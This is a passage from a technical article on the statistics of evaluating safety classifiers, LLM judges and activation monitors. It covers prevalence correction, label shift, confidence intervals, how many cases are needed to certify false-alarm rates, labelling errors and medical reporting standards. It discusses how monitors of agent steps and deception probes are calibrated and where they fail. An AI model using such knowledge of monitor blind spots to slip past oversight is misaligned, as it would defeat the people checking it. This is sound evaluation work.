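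In the example, this is (0.0258 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.58 = 0.0058/0.58, or 1%. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen correction, after Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence.

The denominator is Youden's index, which is 0 for a collapsed classifier. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that the flag rate then carries no information about prevalence. A coin flip, for example, flags half of all messages whether 1% or 90% of them are harmful. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which applies the correction to language models acting as judges, therefore requires a nonzero denominator. A denominator close to zero magnifies errors in the flag rate. If a classifier flags 3% of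 harmful messages and 2% of harmless ones, its flag rate can only lie between 2% and 3%, so an error of 0.1 points in that rate changes the estimated prevalence by 10 points.

When harmful messages are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the FPR even if the classifier is good. Suppose the operator in the running example observes the same flag rate of 2.58% but has measured the FPR slightly wrong:

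| FPR used in the correction | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.8% |
| 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 3.0% | −0.7% |

Edwards and colleagues point out that an impossible result, such as the last one, means that no prevalence could have produced the flag rate under the assumed rates. Those rates may be wrong, or they may come from cases unlike the ones at hand. A small negative value can also be due to chance. For the judge in *SARSteer*, combining its rates on the human-labelled sample with its 0.58% flag rate on the spoken AdvBench requests gives a prevalence of −15%.

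Edwards and colleagues also show how uncertain a corrected estimate can be. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's sensitivity of 94.1% and specificity of 96.9%, both measured in a separate validation study, lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a prevalence anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity, which the validation study measured on only 32 people without HIV.

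### Testing a model's failure rate with an imperfect judge

A developer may only need good evidence that a model's failure rate is below some limit, not the exact rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this that uses a language model as judge. People label a small random sample of the tested model's responses, and the judge labels both that sample and a much larger one. The small sample gives estimates of the judge's TPR and FPR, with failures as the positive cases.

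The test then converts the limit on the true failure rate, α, into a limit on the judge's flag rate:

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

Take a made-up judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, and a limit of 25% failures. A model exactly at the limit would have a flag rate of 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 30%. The model passes only if its flag rate is below 30% by a margin that allows for chance, both in the large sample and in the estimates of TPR and FPR. To keep the risk of passing an unacceptable model at about 5%, the margin is

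1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/*n* + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*n*₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*n*₀],

where *n* is the number of responses in the large sample, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of failures and acceptable responses in the small one. With 10,000 responses in the large sample and 100 in the small one, 25 of them failures, the margin is 5 points. The judge must therefore flag fewer than 25% of the responses, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 19%.

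If the developer knew the judge's TPR and FPR exactly, the second and third terms would vanish, and a model with a failure rate of up to about 24% would usually pass. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate these rates the "oracle gap". With a standard test that used only the 100 human labels, the model's failure rate could be at most about 18% for it to usually pass, so in this example the judge's 10,000 labels raise the limit by about one percentage point.

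Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which the judge helps at all. If the large sample is big enough for its own error to be negligible, the test with the judge is more powerful than human labels alone only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*R* + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − *R*)] / [*R*(1 − *R*)],

where *R* is the true failure rate. This is hard to satisfy when failures are rare. For a limit of 2% and a true rate of 1%, a judge with the rates of the running example falls far short. The right-hand side is 2.9, and the left-hand side is only 0.34. An error of half a point in the FPR would change the estimated failure rate by almost as much as the failure rate itself.

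The experiments used simulated data, two sets of online comments for detecting toxicity and hate speech, and a set of chatbot responses labelled for safety. The tests kept the risk of wrongly passing a model at about 5%. With capable judges, the new test was much more likely than a test using human labels alone to pass a model that deserved to pass. However, prediction-powered inference, which corrects the judge's average using the difference between judge and human labels in the small sample, usually did better still. Feng and colleagues accept this loss of power because their method shows which of the judge's two error rates is the problem. No practical method matched the version of the new test in which the judge's error rates are known.

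The paper describes the 5% limit as a finite-sample guarantee, but its theorem allows an excess over that limit that shrinks only as the samples grow. The paper also warns that the approximation may be poor when the human-labelled sample is very small or failures are rare, and many safety failures are rare.

### The assumption that only the shares change

These calculations assume that the true labels are correct and that the classifier is as likely to catch a harmful case, and as likely to flag a harmless one, in use as in the test set. Only the proportions of harmful and harmless cases may differ, which statisticians call label shift. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) states the condition as P(verdict | true label) being equal in the two sets of data.

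The Rogan–Gladen correction still works under label shift, but corrections that carry over precision do not. If the classifier of the running example were measured on a balanced test set, 97% of flagged messages and 29% of passed ones would be harmful. Applying those percentages to the 258 flagged and 9,742 passed messages in live traffic would give an estimated prevalence of 31%, when the true prevalence is 1%. Prediction-powered inference in its basic form would give 22%. The classifier flags 31% of the test set, 19 points below the true harmful share of 50%, and the method adds those 19 points to the live flag rate of 2.58%.

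Simulations by Lee and colleagues confirm this pattern. The simulations kept the judge's two rates constant, so they show what follows from that assumption but don't test whether it holds in practice. Prediction-powered inference also addresses the problem, by drawing the labelled cases at random from the same traffic.

How a test set was sampled gives some indication of whether the assumption is reasonable. Le Folgoc and colleagues distinguish sampling by label from sampling by features. A tester who draws 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages at random from a platform's traffic changes only the share of harmful messages, so the rates should carry over. A tester who leaves out messages in slang, or messages that reviewers found ambiguous, also changes the kinds of cases within each label.

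The assumption can fail even if the questions and the judge are the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used language models to mark answers to biology questions from two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. With correct answers counted as positive, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a Youden's index of 0.53 on Qwen's answers but only 0.18 on Gemma 3's. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

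| Method | Gemma 3's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −11.5 | −16.5 to −6.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same rates for both models | −21.8 | −34.1 to −11.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −6.6 | −64.1 to +34.6 |
| Refined prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +13.7 | +4.2 to +22.4 |

The correction with shared rates increased the error, and its interval wrongly excludes a lead for Gemma 3. With separate rates, the interval no longer excludes that lead, but it is too wide to be useful. Only the last method correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, although its estimate is nearly three times the true lead.

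Fiedler recommends reporting a judge's TPR, TNR and Youden's index, with confidence intervals, for each model it evaluates before correcting a comparison between models. Similar indices are not enough, because the judge might miss more harmful answers from one model and raise more false alarms on the other. The judge in *SARSteer* needs the same check, both with the defence on and with it off.

### When harm becomes subtler or harmless cases more borderline

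Changes in the cases within each label also affect medical tests, whose performance varies between groups of patients. This variation is called the *spectrum effect*. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as blood sugar level, and a test makes most of its mistakes on people close to the cut-off. It therefore makes fewer mistakes on a sample of very sick and very healthy people than on ordinary patients.

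Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. A first study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds that sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. A second study tests the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. In the first study, 96% of positive results are correct. A doctor who knows that only 10% of patients in general practice have such an infection would correct this to 78%. The second study's rates give 50% at the same prevalence, so adjusting the first study's result for prevalence alone removes less than half of the error.

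A safety test set that pairs openly harmful prompts with everyday questions resembles the first study. To see what could follow, suppose the harmful and harmless messages in the running example each come in two kinds. The classifier treats each kind as before, but the mix changes:

| Kind of message | Share flagged | Original mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open harm | 90% | 50% of harmful | 10% of harmful |
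| Veiled harm | 30% | 50% of harmful | 90% of harmful |
| Everyday harmless | 1% | 95% of harmless | 80% of harmless |
| Borderline harmless | 21% | 5% of harmless | 20% of harmless |

The TPR falls from 60% to 36%, and the FPR rises from 2% to 5%. As before, 100 of the 10,000 messages are harmful, but the classifier now catches 36 of them and raises 495 false alarms, so precision drops from 23% to 7%. An operator who applied the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old rates would estimate that 5.7% of messages were harmful and might report a surge in harmful messages that had not happened.

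The error can also go the other way. In one simulation by Usher-Smith and colleagues, prevalence falls because everyone's underlying value moves down. The people who still have the disease are closer to the cut-off, so sensitivity falls, but most healthy people are further from it, so specificity rises. The positive likelihood ratio increases, so a calculation with the old rates would underestimate precision at the lower prevalence.

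The accuracy of real tests varies too. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose positive likelihood ratio was 17.0 in patients with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, but 3.8 in those with higher pressure. In *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013) examined 23 meta-analyses and found that sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence in 8 of them. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, as in the simulation, but sensitivity showed no consistent pattern.

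*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable" for practical purposes, and leaves the exceptions to more advanced texts. This is reasonable for teaching the arithmetic but riskier for safety classifiers, because people who want to get past a filter have a reason to make their messages less obvious. Leeflang and colleagues suggest that clinicians look for studies with a prevalence similar to their own, since a different prevalence may mean that the patients differ too.

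If a tester reports TPR and FPR for each kind of message, an operator can recombine these rates for a new mix of messages, as in the table above. This would also help with the classifier that detected only the topic. But the operator has to know the new mix, and the method can't account for a kind of harm that was missing from the test.

### Net benefit

Even a correct figure for precision does not settle whether a classifier is worth using. A precision of 23% may be excellent for threats of violence and unacceptable for automatic account bans. Net benefit, which Van Calster and colleagues recommend for medical models, combines prevalence with the relative cost of the two errors:

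net benefit = TP/*N* − *w* × FP/*N* = prevalence × TPR − *w* × (1 − prevalence) × FPR.

The weight *w* is the harm of one false alarm divided by the benefit of one catch. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016) suggests finding it by asking a question such as how many patients a doctor would send for a biopsy to find one cancer. If the answer is ten, the doctor accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, and *w* is 1/9.

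The next table gives the net benefit of the running example per 10,000 messages, in units of one catch. Flagging nothing always scores 0.

| Harmful share | Acceptable false alarms per catch | Classifier | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 60 − 198/9 = 38 | −1,000 |
| 1% | 1 | 60 − 198 = −138 | −9,800 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 6 − 200/9 = −16 | −1,100 |
| 50% | 9 | 3,000 − 100/9 = 2,989 | 4,444 |

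At a prevalence of 1%, the classifier raises 198 false alarms for every 60 catches, so the break-even point is 3.3 false alarms per catch. It is better than flagging nothing if the operator accepts nine false alarms per catch, but worse if the operator accepts only one. An operator who accepts nine needs more than 10% of flags to be correct. One who accepts only one needs more than 50%, which is the same threshold as under plain accuracy.

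The last two rows show how much the classifier's usefulness depends on prevalence. At 0.1%, it is not worth using even for the operator who accepts nine false alarms. At 50%, its precision is very high, but that operator would do better to flag every message, because the classifier misses 2,000 harmful ones. A high net benefit is therefore informative only when compared with the net benefit of flagging everything and of flagging nothing.

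The formula weights every false alarm equally, however many there are. This may be wrong for a team of reviewers with fixed hours, for whom the 301st flag of the day could be a much greater burden than the first.

### Reporting results at several prevalences

A developer rarely knows the prevalence that each customer will face, but can publish results for a range of them. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, a study of tuberculosis testing, recommends paying more attention to absolute numbers, since prevalence determines how many cases a test misses and how many healthy people doctors treat unnecessarily. The table below shows what a developer could publish for the running example, per 100,000 messages. The last column repeats the calculation with the less favourable rates from the changed mix, a TPR of 36% and an FPR of 5%.

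| Harmful share | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Total flags | Precision | Precision with less favourable rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,000 | 4,000 | 1,800 | 7,800 | 77% | 44% |
| 1% | 600 | 400 | 1,980 | 2,580 | 23% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 40 | 1,998 | 2,058 | 3% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 6 | 4 | 2,000 | 2,006 | 0.3% | 0.07% |

An operator can see from the table how many reviewers the flags would require and how many of their decisions would concern harmless messages. But the operator can't tell from the number of flags which of the last two rows applies. Harmful messages are ten times as common in one row as in the other, yet the totals differ by only 52 flags in 100,000 messages, and a small error in the FPR would hide that difference. Checking a sample of the flagged messages is more informative, because about 3 in 100 would be harmful in one case and 3 in 1,000 in the other.

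## How many labelled cases are needed, and what wrong labels do

A table of expected flags is only as reliable as the TPR and FPR used to calculate it. The precision of each rate depends on the number of test cases with the relevant label, not on the total size of the test set. In the running example, the TPR comes from 100 harmful messages and the FPR from 9,900 harmless ones, so the TPR is much less certain.

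### A separate interval for each rate

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The usual textbook interval for a rate *p* measured on *n* cases is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In simulations with 100 cases, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that this interval captured the true value only 92.5% of the time. The interval also has zero width when the measured rate is 0% or 100%. If a classifier raises no false alarms on five harmless cases, for example, the interval for its false alarm rate runs from 0% to 0%.

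The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods on simulated and real AI evaluations and recommends Wilson for yes/no outcomes. For the running example it gives:

| Rate | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
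| TPR | 60/100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| FPR | 198/9,900 | 2.0% | 1.7% to 2.3% |
| Precision | 60/258 | 23% | 19% to 29% |

Another 90,000 harmless messages would greatly narrow the FPR interval but leave the TPR interval unchanged. To halve the width of the TPR interval, the tester needs about 400 harmful messages, which means labelling about 40,000 messages if they are drawn at random from traffic that is 1% harmful. This is a good reason to collect harmful cases separately, provided they resemble the harmful cases in real traffic.

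Results for single categories often rest on very few cases. In the *POLY-GUARD* test on legal misuse, one category had 10 unsafe examples. Granite Guardian (3B) flagged 7 of them, which gives an interval of 40% to 89%, and LLM Guard flagged none, which gives 0% to 28%. The intervals don't overlap, so Granite Guardian almost certainly does better in this category, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

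### The minimum number of harmless cases

Suppose a classifier raises no false alarms on 100 harmless cases. If its true FPR were *p*, this would happen with probability (1 − *p*)^100, which is 5% when *p* is about 3%. An FPR of 3% is therefore still compatible with the result. For *n* cases the limit is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. (The Wilson interval reaches 3.7% here, mainly because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% of the probability above its upper end.)

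The same reasoning gives the number of harmless cases needed to certify a threshold. Suppose a tester scores *n* independent harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest of their scores, so that only a higher score raises an alarm. The true FPR at this threshold is above 5% only if none of the *n* cases came from the top 5% of harmless scores, which has probability 0.95^*n*. To keep that probability at or below 5% for any chosen FPR limit, the tester needs

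*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − FPR limit).

Gao applies this rule to monitors that read a language model's activations. The last column below gives the number needed if the tester uses the second-highest score instead, so one harmless case sets off an alarm.

| FPR limit | Harmless cases needed, highest score | Harmless cases needed, second-highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
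| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Meeting the minimum number of cases does not make the alarm useful, because a threshold above every harmless score may also be above most harmful ones. Gao's monitor for high-stakes messages had 69 harmless cases for setting the threshold, so a 5% limit required setting it at the highest harmless score. The refusal monitor had 372, so its threshold could be set at the twelfth-highest. That left 11 of the 372 cases (3%) above the threshold, which is below the 5% limit because the certificate needs a margin for chance.

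One of Gao's tests used ST-WebAgentBench, in which AI agents operate business software through a browser. It had 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, but a 10% limit on the FPR requires 29. No threshold qualified, so the monitor could never raise an alarm and its FPR was zero. Gao reports that the monitor abstained and does not count the zero as a success. Reporting only "AUC 0.87, no false alarms" would have hidden the fact that the monitor could not raise alarms.

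In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) print "n/a" for the TPR at 1% FPR on every test set with fewer than 100 negatives. One of their test sets for deception probes has 27 honest and 27 deceptive examples, so a single false alarm is already an FPR of 3.7%. They still report AUCs of up to 0.992 for this set, but a high AUC does not guarantee good detection at 1% FPR. Their minimum of 100 negatives is lenient, because it makes an FPR of 1% possible to observe, but certifying that rate takes 299 negatives.

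Certifying a limit on missed attacks also requires enough harmful cases. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that make a language model block attacks with a miss rate certified to be below a chosen limit. One of their methods generates 20 candidate prompts and tests them on held-out attacks. On a small dataset with 149 such attacks, a single candidate could miss up to 9 (6.0%) and still be certified at a 10% limit with 90% confidence. But the best of 20 candidates may just have been lucky, so the method applies a stricter standard to each, allowing only 5 misses (3.4%).

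No candidate prompt met the requirement with either of the two models tested as judges. One rejected prompt missed only 5% of attacks in the final test, but the method could certify it at a 20% limit and not at 10%. With 903 attacks, the number in another of the paper's datasets, a miss rate of about 7% would have been low enough for the 10% limit. A second method, which rewrites prompts in response to the results, found prompts it could certify on the small dataset, so certification with 149 attacks was harder but not impossible.

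### Alarms per step and per task

These minimums count independent cases. The test part of ST-WebAgentBench supplied 2,237 scored steps from 173 runs, but only 28 independent harmless task templates. Steps within a task resemble each other, so a monitor that wrongly flags one will often flag the next. If all ten steps of each task got the same verdict, 1,000 steps from 100 tasks would provide no more evidence than 100 steps, one from each task.

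The choice of unit also changes the rate itself. If a monitor checks every step of an agent's work and has an FPR of *p* per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task of *k* independent steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a 5% FPR per step, Gao gives:

| Steps in the task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks with a false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

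If the steps are not independent, the share of ten-step tasks with a false alarm can be anywhere from 5%, when the same tasks set off all the false alarms, to 50%, when no task sets off more than one. The FPR per step therefore does not determine how many tasks the operator will have to interrupt. The same problem arises in conversations. If its errors were independent, the classifier in the running example, with an FPR of 2% per message, would flag about a third of harmless 20-message conversations.

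The TPR can also rise, since the monitor may have several chances to catch a harmful task. A monitor with a TPR of 60% per step would catch 94% of tasks with three harmful steps if its misses were independent. The gain disappears if the monitor misses all three steps for the same reason, such as an unfamiliar kind of attack.

An operator who wants false alarms in at most 5% of ten-step tasks would need an FPR of about 0.5% per step. Certifying that would take 585 independent harmless steps. Certifying the rate per task takes 59 harmless tasks, which contain 590 steps. Counting by task needs only five more steps, and it works even if the steps within a task are not independent.

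### Wrong labels when harmful cases are rare

More cases narrow the intervals but do not correct wrong labels. Suppose that 99 of the 9,900 messages labelled harmless in the running example are in fact harmful. A perfect classifier flags these 99 along with the 100 messages correctly labelled harmful, and the test counts the 99 as false alarms. Its measured precision is therefore 100/199, or about 50%.

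The next table adds two classifiers. The second makes exactly the same mistakes as the people who labelled the data. The third is the one from the running example, assuming it also flags 60% of the mislabelled messages.

| Classifier | Measured TPR | Measured FPR | Measured precision | Actual TPR | Actual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 1% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Repeats the labelling errors | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
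| Running example | 60% | 2% | 23% | 60% | 46% |

The second classifier misses half of the harmful messages, yet its measured rates look better than the perfect classifier's. This misleading result is a particular risk if a language model supplied the labels and the classifier is a similar model or was trained on that model's output. Even a perfect classifier would appear to have an FPR of 1% (first row), so this test set cannot confirm an FPR below 1%, however many messages it contains.

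Only 99 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, so the labels are 99% accurate, but whoever assigned them missed 99 of the 199 harmful messages. Accuracy is as weak a measure of the people or models that supply the true labels as it is of classifiers.

Labelling harmless messages as harmful distorts the TPR instead. If all 100 harmful messages are labelled correctly but 99 harmless ones are wrongly marked as harmful, a perfect classifier catches only 100 of the 199 messages labelled harmful, so its measured TPR is 50%. The same share of wrong labels would have little effect on a balanced test set. With 5,000 harmful messages and 50 harmless ones mislabelled as harmful, the perfect classifier's measured TPR would be 99%.

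Testers can reduce such errors by having several people label each case. Suppose each annotator wrongly marks 5% of harmless messages as harmful. On 9,900 harmless messages, one annotator would produce 495 wrong "harmful" labels, nearly five times the number of messages that really are harmful. A majority vote of three annotators would produce about 72 if they erred independently, but their errors usually overlap because the same borderline messages tend to mislead all of them. Many projects therefore add adjudication, in which annotators discuss the disputed cases or pass them to someone who decides.

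Projects differ in how much they check their labels. Jawad and colleagues had two annotators check and jointly review the labels of part of one dataset. CivilComments, a large collection of comments from news sites, has at least ten annotators per comment and counts a comment as toxic if half of them say so. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combines 32,460 examples from nine safety datasets, including ToxicChat, under one set of 15 categories. Several language models verified the labels, and people adjudicated. If models verify labels and people see only the cases on which the models disagree, people will miss the errors that all the models share.

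Rechecking only the cases where the classifier disagrees with the label has a similar flaw, because it misses errors that the two share. It would show that the perfect classifier's 99 supposed false alarms came from wrong labels, but it would miss every error made by the classifier that repeats the labelling errors, since that classifier never disagrees with a label. A tester can look for shared errors by also rechecking a random sample of the cases where the classifier and the label agree.

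### Checking only the flagged cases

In live use, reviewers often look only at what the classifier flags. If they check all 258 flagged messages in the running example and find 60 harmful ones, they know the precision is 23%, but they can't calculate the TPR because nobody has counted the harmful messages among the 9,742 that passed. The TPR would be 100% with no misses, 60% with 40, and 1.5% with 4,000. If harmful messages are known to be rare, misses have little effect on the FPR, which is 2.0% with either 0 or 40 misses.

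Medical researchers call this partial verification. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that leaving out the unverified patients makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a made-up example of 500 patients scanned for cancer, in which most patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy but few of the others do.

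| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35/60, or 58%. The correction scales each row up to all its patients, as in the last column. This gives a sensitivity of 67/117, or 57%, and a specificity of 91%, so the scan is better at clearing healthy people than at finding cancer, the opposite of how it looked before the correction.

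The correction assumes that only the scan result affects who has a biopsy. If doctors also chose patients with suspicious symptoms, the 40 biopsies would overstate the number of missed cancers. Even when the assumption holds, the result depends heavily on a few patients. The corrected sensitivity would be 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none.

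Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published work. One study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, based on verified results for 122 of its 435 participants. A single false negative would have reduced that estimate to 70%.

### Sampling the cases that passed

A safety team can avoid the problem of doctors' choices by drawing its own random sample of unflagged messages. In the running example, suppose reviewers read 1,000 of the 9,742 passed messages and find 4 harmful ones. At that rate, there are about 39 misses among all the passed messages, so the estimated TPR is 60/(60 + 39), or 61%. The Wilson interval for 4 in 1,000 runs from 0.16% to 1.02%, which corresponds to about 15 to 100 misses and a TPR between 38% and 80%.

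With a sample of only 200, the reviewers would have a 44% chance of finding no harmful messages. If they found none, they would estimate the TPR at 100%, but the interval would extend down to about 25%.

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), which studies the same problem in document searches, points out that such estimates are also slightly biased, because the estimated number of misses is in the denominator. With samples of 1,000 in the running example, the average estimate would be about 62% instead of 60%. This bias is small compared with the width of the interval.

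*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) calculates how many passed posts a platform would have to label to estimate what share of them is harmful. The margins of error below are relative and use 95% confidence, so a 20% margin on a share of 1% means 0.2 percentage points either way.

| Harmful share of passed posts | Labels for a 20% margin | Labels for a 10% margin |
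|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 |

One test of this used CivilComments and a simple filter that removes comments containing any of ten keywords. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, but it caught only 33% of the toxic comments (its TPR). Toxic comments made up 4.1% of the comments that passed. Estimating that share to within 20% of its true value would put the TPR between 28.9% and 37.9%.

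Stratified sampling needs fewer labels. The tester uses a second classifier to sort the passed messages into groups by score, samples each group, and weights the results by group size. A poor second classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimated share, because people still assign the labels. In the best case, Wei and colleagues needed about half as many labels as with simple random sampling.

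Weighting can change the estimated error rate when experts check a larger share of some groups than of others. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tests a program that checks claims in AI-written medical answers. To look for errors among accepted claims, experts read 11 that a second judge had disputed and a random 89 of the others. The error rate among the disputed claims gets a weight of 11/300, and the rate among the others gets 289/300. If the experts had found 5 errors among the disputed claims and 2 among the others, pooling the 100 claims would give an error rate of 7%, but the weighted rate would be 3.8%.

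A sample also has to be random within each group, because reading from the top of a file can give a misleading rate. For *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), one of the researchers read the first 29 of 300 conversation turns that the study's detectors had passed, and found mistreatment in four (13.8%, interval 5.5% to 30.6%). The study calls this interval nominal because the turns came in clusters. In another of its samples, five of the seven true positives were among the first 22 rows, which is very unlikely in a random order.

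Even a well-drawn sample can give a misleading figure if the report divides by the wrong total. Wei and colleagues use "false negative rate" for the share of passed posts that were harmful, which was 4.1% for the keyword filter. The term usually means the share of toxic comments that the filter passed, which was 67%. Wei and colleagues also calculate the TPR, but a reader who saw only the 4.1% could think that the filter misses very little. In the running example, the two figures are 0.4% and 40%.

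## How medical screening reports test performance

A filter's "false negative rate" can be 4.1% or 67%, depending on the denominator. If the report prints all four counts of the confusion matrix, a reader can tell which rate is meant. Medical researchers have had a standard checklist for reporting the accuracy of diagnostic tests since 2003. The current version, STARD 2015 (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy), has a 2025 extension for tests that use AI.

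### What the STARD checklists require

EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting checklist* lists 30 items that authors should report. Item 23 is a table of results from the test under study (the "index test") against the true labels (the reference standard). For a yes/no test, this table is the confusion matrix. Item 24 covers the accuracy estimates and their precision, such as 95% confidence intervals.

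Authors may choose which measure of accuracy to put in the title or abstract, and AUC is one of the suggested options. Those who choose AUC must still report either the cross-tabulation or the distribution of the test's results for people with and without the disease. Readers can then calculate the rates they need.

Several other items would be just as useful in a report on a safety classifier. The right-hand column gives an equivalent for each.

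| STARD 2015 item | Equivalent for a safety classifier |
|---|---|
| 12a: the cut-off, the reason for it, and whether the authors set it in advance | The threshold, and whether the tester chose it before seeing the results |
| 15: how the authors handled indeterminate results | Whether a verdict such as "controversial" counts as a flag |
| 21a: severity of disease in those who have it | How many harmful cases are open and how many are veiled |
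| 21b: other diagnoses in those without the disease | How many harmless cases are borderline |

Items 21a and 21b help readers judge whether the spectrum effect could have inflated the results.

Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) consulted more than 240 people from different fields and countries before extending the STARD checklist in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. The extension has 18 new or modified items. According to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows the guideline, 14 are new and 4 are revised.

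*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* keeps the 2015 wording on thresholds. Its additions mostly concern data. Authors should describe who labelled the cases and how experienced they were, and give the characteristics of the training, validation and test sets separately. They should also say whether the disease is distributed in the data as it would be among the intended patients. A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts would almost never match the mix a guard model receives in use.

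The item on subgroups is weaker. It covers error analysis and "algorithmic bias and fairness assessments if undertaken", so a study can comply without comparing any subgroups. A report on a safety classifier could likewise comply without mentioning that the classifier failed completely in one category of harm.

### Judging bias with QUADAS-3

A fully reported study can still be badly designed, so reviewers who combine diagnostic studies use a separate tool to judge the risk of bias. The third version of this tool is *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, February 2026). Reviewers first describe the ideal trial for their question, then pick an accuracy estimate from a study and judge how far the methods behind it depart from that ideal. The University of Bristol lists four areas to check for bias: participants, index test, target condition and analysis. For the first three, reviewers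 also judge whether the study fits their question.

The previous version gave one judgement for a whole study. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a paper with several thresholds or test sets now needs a separate judgement for each estimate that matters to the review. Separate judgements would suit papers on guard models, which may report a TPR from randomly sampled traffic next to one from prompts the developer wrote.

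### How often studies give the four counts

Many studies of medical AI leave out the confusion matrix. *Machine Learning for Differentiating Essential Tremor* (Fletcher, Heintzelman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 studies of programs that distinguish essential tremor, a common movement disorder, from other tremors such as those of Parkinson's disease. Of these, 44 reported accuracy, but only 16 reported sensitivity and 18 reported specificity. The reviewers could work out the four counts in the confusion matrix for only 15 studies.

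A reader can learn little from a good accuracy figure without the counts. One of the studies had 17 patients with essential tremor and 23 with Parkinson's disease, and the review lists only its accuracy, 90%. If the test covered each patient once, the program made four mistakes. Its sensitivity for essential tremor could be anywhere from 76%, if all four were missed cases of essential tremor, to 100%, if none were. Another study, with 43 essential tremor patients and 524 Parkinson's patients, had an accuracy of 89%. Always answering "Parkinson's" would have been right for 92% of those patients.

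Publishing both rates also lets readers catch errors. Accuracy must lie between sensitivity and specificity, but it does not in two of the 15 studies for which the review lists both rates. One of these has an accuracy of 92.5%, a sensitivity of 98.47% and a specificity of 100%. Those figures cannot all describe the same verdicts on the same cases, although the mistake could be in the review rather than the original study.

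Other reviews found a higher share of usable studies:

| Use of AI | Studies | Four counts available |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing essential tremor | 46 | 15 (33%) |
| Detecting abnormal lung sounds in children | 15 | 7 (47%) |
| Detecting wheeze in children | 7 | 6 (86%) |
| Diagnosing thyroid cancer from ultrasound | 27 | 18 (67%) |
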